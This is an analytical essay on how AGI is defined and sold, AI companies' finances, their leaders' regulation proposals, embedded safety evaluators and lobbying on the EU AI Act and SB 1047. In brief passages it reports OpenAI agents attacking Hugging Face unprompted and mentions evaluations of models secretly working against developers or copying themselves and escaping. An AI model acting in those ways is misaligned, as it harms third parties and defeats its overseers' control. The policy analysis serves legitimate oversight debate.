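| Aguirre | Match or exceed the best humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence | A brilliant system that needs constant supervision would fail |
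| Rehak | Think abstractly and have creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions | Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023 | Be able to earn early investors about $100 billion | A cure for cancer that OpenAI gave away would earn nothing towards it |

Critics often quote the test in the last row as proof of what the companies really care about. The AI Now Institute calls the test's logic "straightforwardly commercial". The test's history makes it look less absurd, but worse in one way.

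Under their partnership, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, and the wording of OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle a dispute. In a private 2023 agreement, the companies tied AGI to systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that the earliest investors could claim. The Information reported in December 2024 that documents OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, so profit was a condition added to the older definition.

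The figure came from OpenAI's profit cap. In effect, OpenAI was promising not to announce AGI and walk away until it could pay its early investors in full. The columnist Matt Levine had imagined such an exit in 2023, with OpenAI's board writing investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye". A contract needs a test that lawyers can apply, and a sum of money is easier to argue about in court than intelligence. But the original arrangement would have kept AGI from Microsoft, and under the new one that protection began only once OpenAI could pay its investors everything they could claim.

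The companies then weakened the link between AGI and the contract, and later removed it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 they announced that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it remained the same. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* that Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force.

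Microsoft invested early but then negotiated terms that would pay it whether or not AGI arrived. This complicates the idea that investors fall for the promise of AGI.

### Two essays with one pattern

Barkett's paper is about the authority to say what the future will be. It compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). The two men run rival companies and write very differently, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays.

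Amodei and Altman both distance themselves from hype but also hype the technology themselves. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation", but he also predicts the end of most cancer, a doubling of the human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Altman concedes in one sentence that the story will not be "entirely positive", then returns to the "tremendous" upside.

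Altman and Amodei also make AGI sound inevitable. Altman places the Intelligence Age next in a sequence after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He sums up decades of research, spending and rivalry as "deep learning worked". Barkett calls this a passive construction. It is grammatically active, but it does leave out the people who made the decisions. Amodei writes that humanity "was already headed" towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI will get us there faster.

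Altman and Amodei both admit problems but soon make them look manageable. Altman acknowledges that jobs will change, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five things that limit how much intelligence can speed up science, including the slowness of the physical world, but still expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

The fourth move is to make the company seem necessary without mentioning that it is a business. Neither man discusses revenue, investors or competitors. Both use "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes the people building AI, so a company's plans read like humanity's plans.

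Barkett doesn't accuse either man of bad faith, but argues that competitors have good reason to sound different from each other, so if they use the same rhetorical moves, something in their shared position probably leads them to. However, the paper compares only two essays, chosen partly because they were the same kind of writing from the same few weeks. It would help to compare them with hopeful essays by people who had nothing to sell. A doctor writing about malaria vaccines might also deny making grand prophecies, place the vaccine in a long history of progress and answer a few objections. If so, these moves are habits of optimistic writing and have little to do with AI companies.

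It is also hard to see how Amodei could have satisfied Barkett. If he had ignored the risks, he would have looked like a propagandist, but because he discussed them, Barkett counts the discussion as a rhetorical move. Barkett does offer a fair test, which is whether a concession narrows the claims that follow. The limits Amodei concedes arguably do so a little, since he settles on a tenfold speed-up, though he then says he is open to far more. Barkett acknowledges that, without a study of readers, the paper can't show that the essays gave anyone authority. The functional part of the argument, which is about the essays' effects, is therefore untested.

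### Who would pay for AGI?

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, thinks employers would pay for AGI because it could replace workers "one-for-one". He argues that AI can make workers more productive without being AGI, but that AGI could do the whole job without supervision. On this argument, the only strong commercial reason to want AGI rather than better tools is to sell a substitute for employees.

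The potential revenue from AGI is huge. Aguirre puts the world economy at about $100 trillion a year, and labour costs are a large part of it. If they make up half, an industry that captured 2% of them would take in $1 trillion a year. He adds that customers won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but that companies will pay that much to replace somebody's labour.

His best evidence is the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which more or less describes a replacement worker. He also quotes Y Combinator, Altman's old start-up programme, which asked founders to build AI agents that "automate the work entirely". He says companies are much franker about replacing workers in private, but we have only his word for that.

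Parts of the argument have become less accurate since March 2025. Aguirre wrote that most companies and investors avoid the subject in public, but Amodei has publicly predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. According to Hanna and Bender, Andreessen has said that AI will "crash wages", which he presents as good news because goods would become almost free. Businesses also now pay Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it for systems that people still direct, so the market for tools is far larger than Aguirre expected.

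His main point still holds. The abundance leaders promise and the job losses workers fear would come from the same change. If machines do most work cheaply, prices fall and so do many people's wages, while the machines' owners collect what employers used to spend on staff. A leader could sincerely want the abundance and still be selling the replacement of workers. Aguirre thinks those racing to build AGI also want power, because each expects to handle it better than the others would. Cowen has a similar view of the rival chief executives.

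### What the accounts show

The companies' finances can be used to test how much of the money depends on the promise of AGI. Anthropic's figures come from its stock market filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from unnamed sources. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) gives its revenue and reserves, and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives its operating loss.

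| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier | About $50 billion a year, at the rate of late November 2026 |
| Latest growth | 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second | Roughly none in two months |
| Quarterly operating loss | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Money available | $146.6 billion, including a credit line | $130 billion |

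Anthropic received its $17 billion in one quarter, while OpenAI's revenue figure is an annual estimate that combines its subscriptions with projected customer usage. At its quarterly rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year.

Most of Anthropic's reported loss is an accounting charge. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, including a $94 billion charge for notes Anthropic had used to borrow money. Lenders could turn these notes into shares, so the notes rose in value as the company did. Accountants record that increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operating loss was small and came mainly from buying computing at short notice, which costs more than long-term contracts. OpenAI's position is worse. It expects to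 burn $45 billion in cash this year, and at that rate its reserves would last a little under three years.

The largest number in Anthropic's filing is a commitment to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. Associated Press reports that $70 billion of it falls due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at that rate. A company makes commitments this large only if it expects to grow a great deal.

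Anthropic doesn't have to expect AGI to make its spending commitments. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, which a company with two or three times its present revenue might manage. Its investors don't have to expect AGI either. If they paid $1.5 trillion for the company and would be content with a price of 25 times annual profit, they need it to earn about $60 billion a year. At its adjusted operating margin of 15%, it would earn about $10 billion now, so they are betting on a sixfold increase. Several technology companies already earn more than $60 billion a year. $1.5 trillion would be a very low price if investors believed that Anthropic would soon collect a large part of the world's wages.

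Some investors thought Anthropic's initial public offering was expensive. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found the price "too rich for our tastes". He worried about the size of the market and whether Anthropic could hold off competitors, as he might with any fast-growing company. Others disagreed, and by early December the shares were trading 45% above the offering price.

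OpenAI's recent trouble is perhaps the best test of the functional claim. Its revenue is about 20% below what it expected, partly because customers didn't like its newest model. Forlini reports that it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and the valuation it wanted. OpenAI's mission and its promises about AGI haven't changed. If those promises were enough to bring in the money, two slow months shouldn't have made fundraising this hard.

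The promise of AGI is still part of the pitch to investors, though. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying in its filing to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic warns it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. So buyers of the shares were paying for existing sales and for a capability Anthropic hadn't yet achieved.

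Investment seems to depend less on the promise of AGI than it once did. In 2019 OpenAI had little to offer Microsoft except that promise and some encouraging research. It spent Microsoft's money on computers and used them to build models that people wanted, and sales of those models now attract most of the investment. The functional claim therefore explains the early investment much better than the recent investment.

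### When the product works

Many critics make the stronger claim that the promise of AGI hides how little substance the product has. Hanna and Bender argued this at length in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In a shorter article, they describe chatbots as programs that are good at one thing, predicting words from other words. They say that talk of AGI misleads people into thinking such a program can do important work, such as doing science autonomously. Rehak likewise compares a language model to a "stochastic parrot", which repeats sequences of words according to statistical rules and understands nothing.

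This version of the criticism has fared badly. In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers checked the proofs step by step. The AI Now Institute had cited a complaint by Thomas Wolf, of the AI company Hugging Face, that AI tests reward obedient students who can answer questions with known answers, but these theorems had no known proofs to reproduce. Sales are also evidence against the criticism, since Anthropic's revenue could hardly have grown twelvefold in a year if businesses had found its models useless.

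A defender of Hanna and Bender could reasonably reply that a program can prove theorems without understanding them, and that mathematics is unusually easy to check. The institute also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and they may be right. But whether a machine understands its work is a separate question from whether the work is good, and selling a useful machine isn't a con merely because the machine lacks understanding.

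The critics' complaints about who decides and who gains become more serious if AGI works. A few companies' control of AI would be no cause for worry if it could do only trivial tasks, and people won't lose wages to an AI that can't do their jobs. Hanna and Bender, for example, object to California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could help solve homelessness. An AI that proves theorems might well find ways to build cheaper houses, but voters and officials would still have to decide where to put them and who should pay.

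Altman says everyone should gain from AGI by owning a share of the computing that runs it, an idea he calls "universal basic compute". Hanna and Bender ridicule the idea, but in proposing it Altman at least concedes that the benefits won't spread by themselves. People would still need to know how large their share was, whether they could sell it, and who could take it away.

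## Why do AI companies ask to be regulated, and why do sceptics distrust them?

Most industries fight rules that would let a government keep their products off the market. The heads of the leading AI companies have asked for such rules on and off since 2023, and by November 2026 one of them wanted an agency that could stop a company from training a model. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and readers of his work will suspect AI companies of trying to do the same. The leaders' requests have varied over time, and some would suit their companies much better than others.

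### What the leaders have asked for

On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of ability and be able to revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, with tests for dangers such as a model copying itself and escaping. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". Donald Trump had become president in between, and an executive who wanted the government's goodwill had good reason to drop the idea of licensing.

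Amodei moved the other way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that the risks in 2023 and 2024 were too vague to write good rules about, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here", and pointed to what Anthropic's own Mythos Preview had revealed about the danger of cyberattacks.

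He now wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only over those dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, or for private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that these proposals went further than Trump's executive order on AI.

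By July, Altman and Hassabis had published proposals too. All three men wanted outsiders to examine the most powerful models before the public could use them, but Axios found that they disagreed about who should make the final decision. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would pay for his version, and its reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become a condition of reaching the market. Altman based his on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He wanted a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Only Amodei wanted a federal agency that would have the power, from its first day, to block a model.

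In September, Amodei began asking for a slowdown as well as tests. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had started to speed up the development of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were so weak that studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria, but that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

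His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Companies would continue to train models under this plan.

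On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains what most of them would require:

- Risk assessments. A company would assess every frontier model when it starts to train the model or use it internally, because a model can do harm or fall into the wrong hands before release.
- Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
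- Embedded evaluators. Outsiders inside the company would check that its safety practices work as it describes them.
- A speed limit. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a new frontier model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds. A qualified agency would hold back any model that passed certain levels of ability without safety and security to match.

Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, thinks the thresholds and the power to block training amount to something close to a "license to train". That is stricter than the request Altman described to the senators in 2023.

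Anthropic also adopted some of this immediately. Parekh (2026), in an earlier part of *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. He can fairly say that a company waiting alone falls behind its rivals, and that it wouldn't if they all had to wait. But a voluntary two-week wait is a small sacrifice, and gives little evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a three-month one.

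Altman and Brockman published an essay of their own a few hours later. They want shared limits on how far AI's abilities can exceed people's, which developers would raise only as they prove their safeguards work. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September. But as Parekh points out, the essay gives no role to government and proposes no means of enforcement. Over three and a half years, Altman had gone from calling for a federal licence to appealing for restraint, while Amodei had gone from calling for disclosure to calling for something like a licence.

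### A barrier to entry

Sinofsky, Andreessen and Sacks suspect AI companies want rules in order to keep newcomers out, and Sacks said the state laws Anthropic had encouraged were damaging start-ups. Even a well-meant rule can cost a small company far more than a large one.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that every AI developer, whatever its size, must spend $20 million a year on testing, security and lawyers. The largest company's revenue is about what Anthropic would take in over a year at its recent rate.

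| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if companies under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | 40% | nothing |
| Challenger | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Market leader | $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Without an exemption, the rule would probably put the start-up out of business, while the leader would hardly notice it. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would protect the start-up but not the challenger, whose burden would still be more than 100 times the leader's. If the challenger makes a profit of 15% on its revenue, or $90 million, complying with the rule would take more than a fifth of that profit.

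The exemption also makes it expensive for a company to grow past its threshold. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more but has to spend $20 million more, so its owners might prefer to stay small or sell to the leader. A legislature could reduce this problem by charging in proportion to revenue or by phasing in the duties.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A revenue test would exempt Sutskever's start-up while it had nothing to sell, however powerful its models became. Amodei's June proposal uses computing power instead, which would exempt most small companies, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly said rules should reduce the hurdles for those not working at the frontier. Companies above such a threshold need a great deal of money anyway. If a training run costs $1 billion, a $20 million compliance bill adds 2%, so the price of computing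 is a far bigger barrier to newcomers than the rule.

This answer works for start-ups, but less well for developers who give their models away, because they may have no revenue from a model to pay for its testing. An agency can also reverse a release only if the model stays on its developer's computers, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A careful regulator would therefore have to be stricter with open models before release, and open models compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. There may be sound safety reasons for the extra strictness, but companies that sell closed models would still gain from it.

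Limits on speed, unlike paperwork, cost a company more as it grows. If a 90-day wait costs every developer 2% of a year's revenue, the market leader loses $1.36 billion and the challenger $12 million. A capability threshold could be even harder on the leader, which would reach it first and might have to wait there while the others caught up. It would be odd for the leader to want one if it cared only about keeping out competitors.

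Asking for regulation would be less odd if the leader expected to pass. A model passes the thresholds when its safety and security match its abilities, and Anthropic presumably thinks its safety work compares well with that of its rivals. An agency that agreed would hold the others back and let Anthropic proceed. Investors at least didn't treat the November announcement as bad news, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85. They may have thought that the delays would cost little or that a future law would hurt competitors more, or they may have been reacting to something else.

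### Who does the overseeing

A company might willingly accept the cost of oversight if it could influence who did the overseeing. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West warned in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that audits can entrench the technology industry's power and distract from remedies that would change the industry's structure. An auditor usually asks whether a system meets a standard, and seldom whether a company should be building it or own so much of the market.

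Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar case against Amodei in particular. Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, often criticises technology executives' manifestos. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks this makes little difference. He says Amodei has always asked for regulation "of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage", such as requiring every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay selling shares to the public.

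Karpf is right that a company gains an advantage when the law requires a safeguard it has already paid for, because its rivals have to catch up. But a company that had tried a safeguard, found that it worked and wanted others to use it would ask for the same law. Amodei openly describes this as his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them.

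Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, because the June proposal would have let the government block a release. His criticism applies better to Hassabis's plan, under which the industry would pay for the regulator and reviews would at first be voluntary, and better still to OpenAI's November essay.

### Evaluators inside the company

Karpf's most detailed objections are to embedded evaluators. He published them in September, before Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November, so readers can now compare his predictions with the actual terms.

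Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task. Apollo, for example, is looking at whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.

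| Evaluator | Access | What the company can do to the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's | Require redactions, but not veto publication | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and staff | Request redactions, and decline to confirm what employees said | How this limits the conclusions |
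| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | Request redactions, and keep out all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

The METR row relies partly on Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), which reports that Anthropic has no veto. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

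#### Pay

Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators, and how much. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He thinks that if evaluators earn as much, the money will come from people deeply invested in Anthropic, and that if they earn a fifth as much, they will be "glorified apprentices" whom the company's own staff can easily outmatch.

The companies seem to have avoided the crudest form of this problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment in the autumn, only free use of AI models for the work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff won't take OpenAI's money either, though OpenAI will cover the computing. Evaluators can also be well funded. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments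 of about $71 million in six months, enough to employ one person at $400,000 a year for roughly 175 years if METR spent it on nothing else. But METR couldn't match the pay companies offer their most senior engineers, which Karpf puts at eight or nine figures.

Some of the wealth that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away could easily go to groups that work on AI safety. An evaluator that depended on such gifts would have a reason to want Anthropic's share price to stay high, even if the company never paid it anything. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own its shares. A public rule about gifts from shareholders would also be worth having.

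METR looks outnumbered. Its autumn assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews at a company that has recruited thousands of people.

#### The revolving door

Karpf argues that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices, with the same skills as its employees but a fraction of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there. Someone who hopes to join a company in two years has a reason to be polite about it now, so Karpf doesn't think a bribe is necessary.

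OpenAI has partly met this objection, since its protocols include disclosures of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", presumably a wait before people can move between an evaluator and the company. But each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs such screening to keep out spies, but could also use it to keep out a known critic.

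AI companies can also try to buy whole organisations that might assess them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but a firm is in an awkward position to judge a company that might buy it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract than an assessment anyway, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

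Karpf also complains that AI safety is a very small world, and he has a point. METR, which is now assessing OpenAI, grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI and now sits on its foundation's board. These ties don't suggest that anyone has behaved badly, and people have to learn somewhere how to understand frontier models well enough to test them. But a judge with similar ties would normally have to disclose them.

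#### Legal force

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose heavy penalties. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

OpenAI's conduct supports him. In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's employee-like access. Two months later, Transluce described the access it had received from OpenAI as "not comparable" to that. Transluce can ask for more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but thinks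 they fall well short of the pledge. Because no law backed the promise, OpenAI could deliver less than Altman had offered without penalty.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Anthropic kept its promise of access and let METR state its main conclusions freely, but it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for a company worried about a race, and also for one that wants to protect its trade secrets. Outsiders can't judge which motive applied because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

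This finding was also a weak test of METR's independence, because it supports Amodei's case for slowing down and would have pleased potential share buyers that month. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is better evidence of independence, because METR published it despite finding the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Whether a report is secret may matter less than who reads the full version. Bank examiners' reports are confidential too, but the examiners work for an agency that can act on them. OpenAI's terms are arguably better on this point than they look, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation. The committee isn't a government body, but it is one of the few readers that could act on a bad report, since it can halt a release.

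Karpf's comparison is with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. It doesn't quite prove his point, because American law already required Enron to have an audit. Andersen was compromised by its fees from Enron, which came to about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Bank supervision has also failed. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that Fed supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them fast enough. So legal force is necessary, as Karpf says, but evaluators also need independent funding and the willingness to use their powers.

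Amodei had already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and in November he included them in his outline for legislation. If Congress passed such a law, it would meet much of Karpf's third objection, though the two men would still disagree about how much of the law Amodei should write.

### Laws that already exist

Karpf reports that Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, says the commission could already be much more aggressive in enforcing the rules and holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not the business uses AI. As its chair in 2023, Khan said that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

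On this reading, calling for a new agency is a comfortable way to look responsible. The debate may last for years, during which the company carries on and officials can say that a solution is coming. Altman's licensing agency still doesn't exist. Amodei himself compares Congress to Treebeard, the slow walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, so he knows that a law he asks for today may not bind Anthropic for a long time.

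Khan's argument is strongest for harms that have already happened to identifiable people, such as fraud or a faulty product. A court can make the company pay damages, and other companies will take more care. Her argument is weaker for the catastrophes Amodei describes. A company can't compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic, and if the damages would exceed everything it owns, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it careful enough. This is a standard argument for safety rules that apply in advance, and it is why governments inspect nuclear power stations.

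*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that regulation should come on top of existing law and that compliance "should not protect AI companies from liability". A company that wanted future rules to replace present law would instead ask for protection from lawsuits in return for obeying them. Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further in most areas. Large companies usually want one national rule that overrides state laws, and in July all three leaders had preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

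These parts of Part 2 are the hardest to explain as self-interest. But they are only words in an essay, and how the companies lobbied on bills is better evidence of what they want.

### What capture usually looks like

The title of the economist Alex Tabarrok's September 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *What regulatory capture actually looks like*, is a useful question to ask about each proposal. People now use "capture" for almost any rule that a company supports, but economists' standard examples are more specific.

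New York City capped the number of taxi licences in 1937. Nobody could run a yellow cab without one, so by 2014 a licence could cost more than $1 million. In many American states, anyone who wants to build a hospital must prove that the area needs it, and existing hospitals can object. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, until the Supreme Court ruled against the board in 2015. Each rule limited who could enter the market or gave established firms a say in who could, and customers paid more or had less choice.

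Amodei's June proposal doesn't look much like this. It sets no limit on the number of AI companies and gives existing ones no vote on whether a newcomer can enter. It would raise costs, but so do safety rules for aircraft and medicines, which also favour large manufacturers without being a fraud. An economist would want to know whether the tests prevent enough harm to justify discouraging competition, which can't be settled by looking at who proposed them.

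Hassabis's standards body is closer to the dentists' case. Companies would fund it and might eventually have to pass its reviews to enter the market. Whether it became a cartel would depend on who sat on its board and whether a start-up that failed a review could appeal to someone outside the industry.

The agreement to slow down carries a more serious risk. The law normally treats an agreement between competitors to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, as a conspiracy against their customers. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Such an agreement could give safety researchers time, but it could also let the companies cut their enormous spending on competing with each other. The government could reduce the danger by setting the limits itself and ending them once safety had caught up, since a cartel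 would want to keep them.

Sceptics pay much less attention to export controls, the proposal most like Stigler's oil quotas. Amodei wants the US to maintain its controls, which keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and he supports three bills on the subject. He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build very powerful AI, a view that people with no financial stake in Anthropic can share. But the controls hold back some of the company's strongest foreign rivals, so Anthropic would profit from them even if his argument were wrong.

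## What did the companies do when real laws were proposed?

A company can support, oppose or try to change the text of a specific bill, and the two main suspicions about AI companies predict different responses. A leading company that wants to keep new competitors out should support rules that are expensive for everyone and resist exemptions for small firms. A company that simply dislikes regulation should oppose binding rules or try to weaken them, perhaps by arguing that some other government should decide.

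### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The maker of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, has to document it, manage its risks and make sure people can oversee it. In 2022 European lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk too, since customers could use them for almost anything.

Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose AI models as high-risk. In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, the company argued of its main language model at the time that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use a model for risky purposes, not on those that build it. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk,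 and gave their makers a shorter list of duties.

OpenAI asked lawmakers to leave out heavy duties on every general-purpose model. This is nearly the opposite of building a barrier to entry, because those duties would have hurt OpenAI's smaller competitors most. Leaving them out would have moved the costs to the companies' customers, many of them much smaller than OpenAI.

The timing slightly complicates the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI sent its paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, so he could have changed his mind in between. But eight days after that hearing, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He took this back within days.

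Nobody has shown that OpenAI's paper changed the law, and much larger companies wanted the same thing. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, was also tougher on the biggest models than the Parliament's text. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer has to test such a model for serious dangers and report serious incidents. When the EU published a voluntary code in 2025 to help companies comply, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

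### California's SB 1047

California came close to passing a much stricter law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

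An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have created a state agency for frontier models and let California's attorney general sue a company for poor precautions before any harm had happened. In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the agency and narrow the power to sue, among other changes, and he accepted many of its requests. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

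OpenAI opposed the bill even after the changes. It argued that the law would drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should make the rules for frontier AI. Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm a16z opposed it too. Musk supported it, although it would probably have covered xAI. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous.

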